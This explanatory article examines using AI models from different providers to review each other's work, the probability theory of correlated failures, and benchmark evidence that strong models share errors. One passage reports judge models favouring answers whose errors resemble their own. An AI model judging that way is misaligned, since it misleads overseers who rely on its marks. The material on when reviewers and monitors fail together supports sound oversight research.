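# Checking AI Output with Models from Different Platforms

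## What cross-platform verification is and what it assumes

Cross-platform verification means having an AI model from one provider check work produced by another provider's model before anyone relies on it. Most of the published experience comes from software, where coding agents (language models that read files, edit them and run commands) write changes faster than people can read them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. People bring in a second provider because they believe that models from different companies make different mistakes.

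UT Austin's teaching slides *Models should verify each other* give a small example. A user tells a coding agent that cache entries are leaking between tenants (separate customers who share one system) and asks it to fix the cache key, the label the program uses to store and find each entry. The agent edits the file, adds a test and runs the test suite. Every test passes, and the agent reports that the fix is correct. The user then asks for a review from the other provider's model, with "Do a Claude review" in Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) or "Do a Codex review" in Claude Code (Anthropic's). A script saves a snapshot of the diff, a line-by-line record of the change, and starts the reviewer in a new session with that snapshot, a short instruction and read-only access to the files.

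The reviewer returns three numbered findings. The serious one is that two tenants with the same user ID still share a cache entry, so the leak remains. The other two are a missing test with two tenants and one user ID, and unclear documentation of the key. The agent that wrote the change must answer each finding exactly once. It fixes the leak by putting the tenant ID into the key, and adds a test. It accepts the documentation finding but disputes the missing test, because an existing test already creates user 7 under two tenants and fails against the old key. The reviewer verifies this in the next round. If a blocking disagreement remains after the last permitted round, a person decides.

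The author model is the model that wrote the code. In cross-platform review, a model from another family (a developer's line of related models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini) reviews the code on another platform. The obvious alternative is fresh-session review, in which the author model reviews its own code in a new session without the original conversation.

Reviewers raise false alarms, so an adjudicator has to decide which findings stand. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) describes a developer's own set-up in which Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews a change after Claude has reviewed it. Claude then checks each finding against the code; about one in four findings turned out to be wrong. At Shopware, a developer had Codex review code from Claude Code and checked the findings personally; roughly twenty-five of about thirty held up. Leaving adjudication to the model that wrote the code saves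 the developer time, but a model that missed a bug when writing the code may also reject the finding that describes it.

### Critics, panels and votes

The cache example has one critic. A second model comments on the author model's work, and the author model usually makes any revisions. GitHub's Copilot has a built-in critic of this kind, and GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* states that the main agent decides what to do with the feedback. Microsoft's Researcher uses the same arrangement outside programming. In its Critique feature, GPT writes a research report and Claude goes over the draft for structure, completeness and citations.

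A team can also send the same work to several reviewers in parallel. *The Star Chamber*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes an add-on for Claude Code that sends a change to models from several providers at once and combines their comments by consensus. The *ai-jury* package adds a round in which the reviewers cross-examine each other's findings. A chair model then writes the verdict, or the panel votes on it. Parallel reviewers can also all come from one platform. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) explains that Anthropic runs a team of review agents on nearly every change its engineers propose. paddo objects that the agents that look for bugs and the agents that vote on their findings are all Claude.

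A panel that forwards every reviewer's findings catches more defects, but also raises more false alarms, than one that keeps only the findings several reviewers report. The stricter rule discards defects that only one reviewer noticed, and catching those was the reason for using different reviewers.

In a vote, several models answer the same question separately, and the most common answer wins without anyone reviewing the answers. This only works when a program can compare the answers, as it can with numbers, labels or yes/no answers. Two long pieces of code will rarely match word for word. Microsoft's Model Council runs one question through GPT and Claude but doesn't pick a winner. It gives the reader both full reports and a summary of where they agree and differ, and leaves the choice to them.

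A shared failure also looks different in a vote than with a critic. With a critic, it is a defect that the author model made and the critic passed. In a vote, two models can both be wrong but give different answers, and their disagreement is at least visible. The damaging case is when they give the same wrong answer.

### What changes when the platform changes

A platform is a model together with what its provider or host puts around it, and it can be divided into four layers. The first is the weights, the numbers set during training that the model uses to turn an input into an output. If training left a gap in what the model can detect, that gap is in the weights. The second layer is the provider's instructions and safeguards. The third is the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, files and tools and runs it step by step. The fourth is the hosting, the machines and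 routing that serve requests.

Each of the outer layers can cause failures even when the weights don't change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two examples. In April 2026 the company added an instruction to Claude Code telling the model to keep its text short, and later testing showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two different models. In the other case, a fault in the harness made Claude Code discard the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour, and users complained of forgetfulness and repetition. The company says its API, the direct connection through which other programs call the models, was unaffected.

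The hosting layer had also had a fault some eight months earlier. Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. In August 2025, a routing bug began sending some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers with the wrong configuration. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, while the peak on Amazon's service was 0.18% and the figure on Google's stayed below 0.0004%. One model sold through two clouds therefore counts as two platforms, and a customer who compared their outputs during that month could have caught the routing fault. But both platforms run the same weights, so they share any gaps in what Claude learned in training.

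Which layers differ therefore depends on the set-up.

| Set-up | Weights | Instructions and safeguards | Harness | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-session review in the same tool | same | same | same | same |
| One Claude model, through Anthropic and through Amazon | same | may differ | whatever the customer runs | different |
| Claude author and GPT critic inside Copilot | different | partly shared | shared | different |
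| Claude Code author and Codex reviewer | different | different | different | usually different |

GitHub's hosting documentation lists Amazon, Anthropic and Google as hosts for Copilot's Claude models, and OpenAI and Azure as hosts for its GPT models, but GitHub's own content filters sit in front of both. The setup in the last row no longer requires two separate tools. In March 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that, according to *codex-plugin-cc* (2026), gives Claude Code users direct access to Codex's own review engine, so both the harness and the model change.

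*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) separates context independence, where the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work, from model independence, where the reviewer is a different model. Sending code to another provider normally brings both at once, which makes it hard to say where a gain comes from. Some of the benefit may come from starting a new session, which is also possible with the model that wrote the code. Song's experiment has this problem too. The reviewers ran under different system instructions (Claude Code's, Codex's, and none for Gemini), and the records show which model setting the experimenter requested but don't confirm which model the provider served. Song therefore grants that none of the comparisons isolates model independence.

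### How different the models are

Calling a Claude model and a GPT model architecturally distinct is usually an inference from the names of the companies. Stanford researchers score the large developers each year on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the new edition also added indicators and companies. Developers disclosed the least about training data and training compute. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* lists Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI as scoring on none of the indicators for basic information about the model itself, such as size and architecture. A buyer who pairs GPT with Gemini therefore has little information from either company about how differently the two are built.

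From what outsiders know, the leading language models appear to have a lot in common. Most are variants of the transformer, a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of word fragments and repeatedly updates each fragment's representation with a weighted mix of the others, computing the weights from the text itself. Two transformers can still differ in size, data, training method and other ways, any of which may matter more for their errors than the basic design does. Outsiders can know that two models come from different companies, but they can mostly only guess whether the architectures differ, and neither difference would show that the models make different errors.

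### Three degrees of separation between failures

People who recommend a second model often say it has different blind spots, which can be a weak claim or a much stronger one. Suppose an author model gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and a reviewer misses 20% of the defects in a broad test that draws them from many sources. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each wrong task contains one defect and that the author model repairs every defect the reviewer catches. Out of 1,000 tasks, 100 are wrong. How many of those get past the reviewer?

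If the two models' failures don't overlap, none of the author model's 100 errors get through. The reviewer still has a 20% miss rate, but it misses only the kinds of errors that this author model never makes. If the failures are independent, the reviewer is no more or less likely to fail on the tasks where the author model failed. It then misses its usual 20% of the 100 errors, so 20 tasks, or 2% of the total, go out wrong. If the overlap is complete, all the author model's errors are of kinds that the reviewer cannot detect. All 100 get through and the review achieves nothing, even though the reviewer's score on the broad test is unchanged.

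| How the failures fall | Reviewer's miss rate on this author's errors | Wrong tasks that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-overlapping | 0% | 0 |
| Independent | 20% | 20 |
| Partly overlapping | 50% | 50 |
| Fully overlapping | 100% | 100 |

A claim that failures are only less correlated belongs in the "partly overlapping" row. For example, the author model might miss 80 of its 100 errors when reviewing its own work in a fresh session, while a model from another provider might miss 50. Changing the reviewer would then catch 30 more errors, which may well be worth the money, but the 50 missed errors would still be two and a half times the 20 expected from multiplying 10% by 20%.

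A reviewer's average miss rate can mislead, because the errors that get through depend on its miss rate for the particular author it is checking. Suppose the author gets 10% of tasks wrong. A reviewer that misses 30% of errors, both on average and for this author, lets through wrong answers on 3% of tasks. A reviewer that misses only 20% on average but 60% of this author's errors lets them through on 6%. There is some evidence that real reviewers' miss rates vary with the author. Greptile, which sells code review, ran the review features of Codex and Claude Code three times on each of a set of proposed changes and found that each model caught more of the serious bugs in the other's code than in its own. This was a vendor's own test, and a language model judged which comments matched a known bug.

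### For and against a second provider

Advocates argue that a model reviewing its own work has, as GitHub put it when announcing its critic, "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots." A model from another developer learned from different data with different methods, so its blind spots should differ. On this view, rerunning the original model or having five copies vote does not help, because the copies share the same blind spots. paddo gives examples from replaying real code changes. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol dropped one instruction in all four of its runs, while Claude Sonnet never did so in 80 runs. On another change, however, no model from any lab passed.

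Advocates do not always distinguish lower correlation from independence. GitHub's documentation describes the critic as "less likely to share the same blind spots", which is a claim of lower correlation, but the next sentence refers to "two independent perspectives", which is a much stronger claim. In the arithmetic above, independence gives a figure of 20, whereas lower correlation implies only some figure under 100.

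Sceptics also start from training, but draw the opposite conclusion. Developers use similar data, architectures and techniques, so their models may have similar gaps. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls the result a monoculture and holds that systems built on nominally different models can still form one. Its main concern is that when two reviewers share a blind spot, both confidently pass the work, and the person in charge takes their agreement as confirmation. An organisation that treats agreement as a sign of reliability would then be most reassured in just the cases where its checks had failed together. Song, who does not oppose the practice, makes the narrower point that a different developer does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors.

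The sceptics accept diversity in principle but question whether buying from a second provider is enough to get it. Gradient Institute, for example, recommends judges with "meaningfully different training lineages", alongside human review and rule-based checks.

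## What probability theory says about checkers that fail together

Engineers argued about this question decades before anyone used one language model to check another. For aircraft and railway signalling, they considered running several versions of a program side by side, each written by a separate team, so that one team's mistake would not bring down the whole system. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even teams working in perfect isolation will not necessarily write programs that fail independently, contrary to what many had assumed.

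### Why separate work still fails together

Hiring a team to write a program can be modeled as drawing one at random from all the programs that teams might write to a given specification. The share of these programs that fail on case x is θ(x). An easy case has a θ near 0, and a case that half of the programs fail has a θ of 0.5.

Now draw two programs separately and run both on the same case x. The draws have nothing to do with each other, so both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². On any one case, then, the failures are independent. In use the cases vary, and the overall failure rate is an average across them in which common cases count for more. If E stands for that average:

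P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both programs fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the cases. It equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average, E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives Eckhardt and Lee's result for two programs:

P(both programs fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be (E[θ])², without the variance term. A variance can't be negative, so two programs drawn this way fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The rates are equal only if θ is the same on every case that could come up, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

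Suppose 90% of cases are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.5. One program fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9% of cases. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 5.9% of 5.9% of cases, or 0.35%. In fact both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5% of cases, about seven times as many.

The programs tend to fail together even though neither team copied the other's mistakes, because a failure by the first program is evidence that the case is hard. About 85% of its failures are on hard cases, where the second program fails half the time. So once the first program has failed, the second fails with probability 43% rather than 5.9%.

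Even reliable programs can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because the excess depends on how unevenly failures are spread across inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of the traffic and no program fails on it, so a randomly chosen program fails only 0.58% of the time. Two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, against 0.0034% under independence, so adding the second program removes only about a third of the first one's failures.

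Eckhardt and Lee also calculated what happens when more programs vote. In one of their hypothetical populations, a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude. When the calculation accounts for some inputs being harder than others, the cut is about two orders of magnitude, and getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs. On inputs where most programs fail, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three fails 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%.

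The result applies fairly directly to language models. A model picks its words partly at random, so θ(x) can be the probability that one run fails on case x. Two runs in fresh sessions are separate draws, and the formula gives the rate at which both fail. For the code change that Claude Opus got wrong in all four of paddo's runs, θ may have been close to 1. If so, a fifth run would have been a poor check on the other four.

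### What a different development method can change

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programs come from different development methods, with different programming languages or testing procedures for example. Each case now has two difficulties, θA(x) for programs written by method A and θB(x) for those written by method B. On a given case both programs fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over the cases gives:

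P(both programs fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If each case is as hard for A as it is for B, the covariance equals Eckhardt and Lee's variance. Because the covariance can be negative, two methods can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

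In the earlier example, suppose method B also has 10% hard cases, with the same values of θ, but none of them are hard for method A. Then 80% of cases are easy for both, 10% are hard only for A and 10% are hard only for B. The two programs fail together on 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.11% of cases, less than a third of the rate if their failures were independent. The table gives some intermediate overlaps. At every overlap, each program alone fails on 5.9% of cases.

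| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Cases on which both fail |
|---|---|
| All | 2.5% |
| Half | 1.3% |
| One tenth | 0.35% |
| None | 0.11% |

When 10% of all cases are hard for B, chance alone would produce an overlap of one tenth, so that overlap gives the same result as independence.

This is the formal case for using a second platform. Running the same model twice puts a buyer in the top row of the table, and switching to another provider's model moves the buyer down if that model's hard cases are different. The formula does not show how far down, and two models with identical scores could belong in any of the four rows.

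The square (θA − θB)² can't be negative, so θA × θB is never more than the average of θA² and θB². Averaged over the cases, this guarantees that a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of the rates for two A programs and two B programs. The guarantee is weak, because the mixed pair can still fail together more often than the better of those two pairs. Suppose method B produces programs that fail half the time on every case. Their failures are independent of A's, since B's difficulty never varies, but the mixed pair still fails together on 5.9% × 50% = 2.95% of cases, compared with 2.5% for two A programs. Littlewood and colleagues warn project managers about this trade-off between a partner's reliability and its diversity. In model review, a weak reviewer from another provider can therefore be a worse choice than a strong one from the same provider.

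They also doubted that anyone could count on a negative covariance in practice. The known examples were a positive covariance in Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call rather contrived. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that failures in code written by language models are strongly correlated, and that mixed sets of models gave the most improvement, though it was still limited.

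### From writing twice to writing and reviewing

In the set-ups above, both programs do the same job, whereas a reviewer looks for defects in existing work. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied closely related mathematics to this kind of work in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They found that the benefit of combining techniques depends on both the effectiveness of each technique and the dependence between them.

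Let θA(x) be the probability that the author model makes a defect on case x, and m(x) the probability that the reviewer misses such a defect. Then:

P(defect gets through) = E[θA] × E[m] + Cov(θA, m)

In the earlier arithmetic for 1,000 tasks, 20 wrong ones got through under independence and 50 under partial overlap. The extra 30 come from the covariance, which is positive because the reviewer does worst on the kinds of task where this author makes most of its errors.

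The formula also allows for the possibility that fresh-session review helps. Writing code and reading it for defects are different tasks, so a model's θ and m need not rise on the same cases, even though the same weights produce both. A model might often fail to separate tenants when it writes a cache key, yet reliably catch that mistake when prompted to look for leaks in a new session. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

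### Averages and particular pairs

Eckhardt and Lee's result, like Littlewood and Miller's, is an average over all the pairs of programs that the teams might have written, so any one pair may do much better or much worse. Two programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs, but Eckhardt and Lee compare generalizing from such a pair to declaring a coin biased after two heads in two tosses.

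The same algebra holds for the particular pair of review tools that a company buys. Each tool gets a score of 1 on the cases where it fails and 0 on the rest. The joint failure rate is then the product of the two failure rates plus the covariance of the scores. Calculating the covariance exactly would require knowing how both tools behave on every possible case, which is normally impossible.

Failure rates for separate classes of case are easier to get, and they give a better estimate than a single overall rate. If a tester knows only that both systems fail 5.9% of the time, multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.35%. But suppose the tester also knows that both fail 1% of the time on one class of case and 50% of the time on another. Multiplying within each class and then averaging gives 2.5%. Littlewood and colleagues expect failures within a class to be positively correlated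 too, since its cases tend to pose similar problems. They therefore treat the averaged figure as the lowest joint failure rate anyone may claim, and the true rate is probably higher.

### Why pairwise correlation is not enough for three

Researchers usually report the overlap between two systems as the pairwise error correlation, ρ. It is the covariance of the 0/1 failure scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. For two systems with failure rates p and q, ρ determines the co-failure rate β, the share of cases on which both fail:

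β = pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

In the earlier example, where both programs fail on 5.9% of cases, a shared set of hard cases gives a ρ of 0.39. Moving B's hard cases elsewhere lowers ρ only to −0.04. If the programs never failed together, ρ would be −0.06, so a ρ close to zero needs careful reading when failures are rare. A ρ of 0.05 would raise joint failures to 0.63%, nearly twice the rate under independence.

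With three or more systems, the pairwise correlations no longer determine β. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this with a small construction. Suppose systems A, B and C are each wrong on half of all cases and every pair is uncorrelated, so any two are both wrong on a quarter of cases. The table shows three ways to arrange this over eight equally likely cases. The proof uses the outer columns. In the middle column, all three systems err independently.

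| Which systems are wrong | Always an even number wrong | Independent | Always an odd number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 cases | 1 case | 0 cases |
| Only A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Only C | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Co-failure rate β** | **0%** | **12.5%** | **25%** |

In every column, A, B and C are each wrong on four of the eight cases. Any two of them are both wrong on two of the eight, which is 25%, or half of a half. Comparing the systems two at a time therefore gives identical tables and a ρ of 0 for all three arrangements. But all three systems fail together on none of the cases in one arrangement and on a quarter of them in another.

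The outer columns work because the results of any two systems determine the result of the third. In the even arrangement, C is wrong exactly when one of A and B is wrong and the other is right, but knowing only A's result or only B's doesn't help predict C's. Real models are unlikely to follow such an exact rule, but no statistic calculated only from pairs can rule out this kind of pattern. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee questioned whether a single correlation coefficient could describe failures whose probability varies with the input.

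For large panels, a simpler pattern probably matters more. In another of Chen's models, every system fails on a fixed share of cases, and the systems fail independently on the rest. Suppose every system fails on the same 5% of cases and each fails on 10% of the others, so each fails on 14.5% overall. Two systems both fail on 5.95% of cases, three all fail on 5.1%, and ten all fail on 5.0%. Multiplying the overall failure rates would give 2.1%, 0.3% and about four in a billion.

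Systems after the second or third therefore add almost nothing. A standard correlation model, the Gaussian copula, treats failures as the result of correlated bell-curve variables. When fitted to pairs of systems, it gives the right co-failure rate for two, but its prediction falls towards zero as the panel grows, while the real rate stays at 5%. Chen found some evidence of such a floor in real models, with all 67 in one test failing together on about 5% of the mathematics problems.

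### A ceiling on choosing between answers

The co-failure rate also limits how much can be gained by choosing between the models' answers. A router picks which model will answer a question. A cascade asks a cheap model first and goes on to a stronger one if the first answer looks unreliable. Like a vote, both return one of the models' answers.

Chen proves in a few lines that no method that returns one of the models' answers can be right more often than 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. On those questions, any answer the method returns is wrong. Only a selector that found the correct answer whenever any model had given it would reach this limit. Chen credits the limit to older work on combining classifiers, where such a selector is called Oracle.

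If the best single model is wrong on 10% of questions and all the models are wrong together on 4%, selecting among them can improve on the best model by at most 6 percentage points. A small β doesn't guarantee a large gain from combining models, because the best model may already be close to the ceiling, and a practical method may not reach it. In the three-system table, if the number of wrong systems is always even, the ceiling is 100%, but a majority vote on yes/no questions is right only 25% of the time because two systems are wrong together on three quarters of the questions. If the number is always odd, the ceiling is only 75%, but the vote reaches it.

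The proof assumes that the output is one of the answers used to calculate β, so it does not cover a critique that leads the author model to write something new. In the cache example, the version that closed the leak did not exist when the review began. Two models that would each fail a task alone can sometimes complete it together, if one recognises the other's error and the author can then repair it. A model that merges several drafts into a new text can also exceed the ceiling.

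Chen includes debate between models in the methods the ceiling covers. This holds as long as the final answer is one of those used to calculate β. If the debaters change their answers during the debate, the original β no longer sets the limit, and a new one has to be calculated from the revised answers.

Being free of the ceiling doesn't guarantee a better result, because a mistaken critique can lead the author to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

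For a panel of reviewers, β is the share of defects that all of them miss. Union recall is the share that at least one of them finds, which equals 1 − β. A rule that only keeps or discards the reviewers' findings cannot catch a larger share than that. An adjudicator who reads the code while checking a finding might notice a defect that no reviewer reported.

### Either reviewer, or both

Suppose two reviewers each catch 50% of defects and wrongly flag 10% of sound items, and their errors are statistically independent. If one flag is enough to reject an item, a defect escapes only when both reviewers miss it, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so the pair catches 75% of defects. A sound item passes only when neither flags it, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the pair wrongly flags 19% of sound items. If both must flag an item to reject it, the pair catches 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of defects and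 wrongly flags 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of sound items.

Overlap between the reviewers' errors changes all four figures. If both reviewers miss a share β of defects, "either flags" catches 1 − β. Since each reviewer catches half of the defects, "both flag" catches exactly β, so overlap raises one rule's catch rate by as much as it lowers the other's. If both wrongly flag a share f of sound items, "both flag" raises false alarms on f of them and "either flags" on 20% − f.

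| How the two reviewers' errors fall | Either flags: defects caught | Either flags: sound items flagged | Both flag: defects caught | Both flag: sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same item | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Independently | 75% | 19% | 25% | 1% |
| With a correlation of 0.4 | 65% | 15.4% | 35% | 4.6% |
| Always on the same items | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

A team that acts on every flag wants reviewers who miss different defects. If it acts only when both reviewers flag an item, it wants reviewers who find the same defects but raise false alarms on different items. In a real pair, the correlation between missed defects can differ from the correlation between false alarms, although the table uses the same value for both.

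How much false alarms matter depends on how much of the work is sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are defective, and a single reviewer flags 50 of the defective items and 90 of the sound ones. If a flag from either of two such independent reviewers is enough, they catch 75 defects but also flag 171 sound items, so 30% of the flags are right. If both must flag an item, they catch 25 defects and flag 9 sound items, and 74% of the flags are right. With a correlation of 0.4 between the reviewers, the 74% drops to 46%, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of a real defect than agreement between independent reviewers.

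A third reviewer allows a compromise, which is to flag an item if at least two of the three flag it. With independent reviewers of the same quality, this rule catches 50% of defects, as many as one reviewer alone, and cuts false alarms from 10% to 2.8%. But those figures require more than independence between each pair. If the misses follow the even or odd pattern in the three-system table, the rule catches 25% or 75% of defects, respectively, although every pair of reviewers is uncorrelated. Littlewood and Miller found no simple way to choose development methods under a two-out-of-three rule without relying on conditions nobody could verify in practice. Littlewood and colleagues add that three programs from different methods can do worse under this rule than three from one method, even when all the methods are equally reliable.

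## How far models from different providers share errors on benchmarks

The formulas leave only one thing to measure, which is how far the cases that are hard for one company's model are also hard for another's. This is easiest to measure on question benchmarks, because hundreds of models have already answered the same questions.

### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures, for every pair of models, how often both chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. The models' answers came from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's covered 349 open models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm covered 71 models, many of them proprietary, and 14,042 questions with four options.

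When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. On Hugging Face the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random picking. Agreement was higher than random for 97.5% of pairs on Helm and for all pairs on Hugging Face.

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A pair that fails together on only two questions in 10,000, but picks the same wrong option both times, scores 100%. The measure is still relevant to voting, where the damaging case is two models agreeing on a wrong answer.

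Random picking is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one. They ran 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and Grok, five times each on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly the wrong answers attract models in general, and counted only agreement beyond what this estimate predicted.

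Agreement was above chance in every group of pairs, but the amount varied, so the choice of partner matters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement averaged 0.167 among pairs with the most similar free-text answers and 0.086 among pairs with the least similar. Similarity was measured by how well a compression program could shrink the two models' answers together.

### Changing the model and changing the company

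Kim and colleagues then examined which features of a pair of models are associated with shared errors. On Helm, coming from the same company added 2.2 percentage points to the rate of matching wrong answers, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13.6 points. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 points, sharing a base architecture added 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy added about 5.

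Models bought from different companies can also make nearly the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and those questions made up about 22% of the benchmark. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Chen measured the pairwise error correlation ρ for 15 models from nine families, first on a mix of fairly easy benchmarks and then on a harder one, MMLU-Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured it in a task closer to review. It had each model pick the better of two responses to a prompt, then compared the picks with the reference labels of RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. The strongest judges included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models.

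| Average ρ | One model, run repeatedly | Two models, same family or company | Two models, different ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, easier mix | not reported | 0.528 | 0.459 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.80 | 0.402 | 0.380 |
| Hossain and colleagues, strong judges | not reported | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The 0.80 correlation comes from repeated answers by the single best model on MMLU-Pro. Switching to another model roughly halves the correlation, and whether that model comes from a different company hardly matters. These are averages over small pools, and answering a question again is not the same as reviewing an answer in a fresh session. Still, they are a reason to try a second model from the original company before crediting the whole improvement to the change of company.

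Lower correlation improved the accuracy of a vote when the models were about equally good. On MMLU-Pro, three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average, and they won under all 60 ways Chen split the data. On mathematics the gain was 2.0 points, which could have been chance. Two weak models can outvote a strong one, however, and when Chen formed all 455 possible trios from the 15 models without matching their accuracy, the vote was on average less accurate than the trio's best member, by 10 points on the harder set and 2 on the easier one.

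### Better models share more of their errors

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure, CAPA, compares their agreement with what chance would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

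Observed agreement is the probability that both models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the same probability for two hypothetical models that are as accurate as the pair being compared, but whose errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 65.3%. If their observed agreement is 80%, CAPA is 0.42.

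Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger in models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, which is evidence against the explanation that strong models fail only on hard questions, where all models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same link with accuracy after controlling for company and architecture.

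Neither team tested the models on sale now, but Hossain and colleagues did, and their three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI fit the pattern. Each was 91–93% accurate on RewardBench, the average ρ among them was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open-weight judges (models whose weights anyone can download) averaged 66% accuracy and a ρ of 0.20.

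A pair of judges with a higher ρ can still fail together less often. Two judges that each err on 8% of items, with a ρ of 0.56, err together on 4.8% of them. Two that each err on 34%, with a ρ of 0.20, err together on 16%. The stronger pair is clearly better, but when one of its judges errs, the other also errs about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the weaker pair. The second judge in the stronger pair is therefore less of a safeguard than its 8% error rate suggests.

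Correlations between strong and weak judges are much lower, averaging 0.07. Hossain and colleagues use the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) to calculate how many independent judges would provide the same statistical information as n judges with correlation ρ. Their six strong judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding the five small ones raised this to 3.8. But on RewardBench the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, the larger panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0% for the three.

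Shared errors also affect how one model marks another. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

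Shared errors can inflate a model's score even without favouritism. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, every shared mistake counted as correct. Each judge therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated stronger models, because wherever its own answer was wrong, it marked the right answer as an error. A reviewer from another company will also accept a wrong answer wherever it makes the same mistake as the model it is checking.

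### Questions that every model fails

Chen also measured the co-failure rate β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, which limits how accurate any method of choosing between their answers can be. All 15 models failed together on 3.3% of the easier mix and 3.0% of MMLU-Pro. The best single model was right on 92.3% of the easier mix, so choosing a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have added 4.4 points there. It would have added 12 points on MMLU-Pro.

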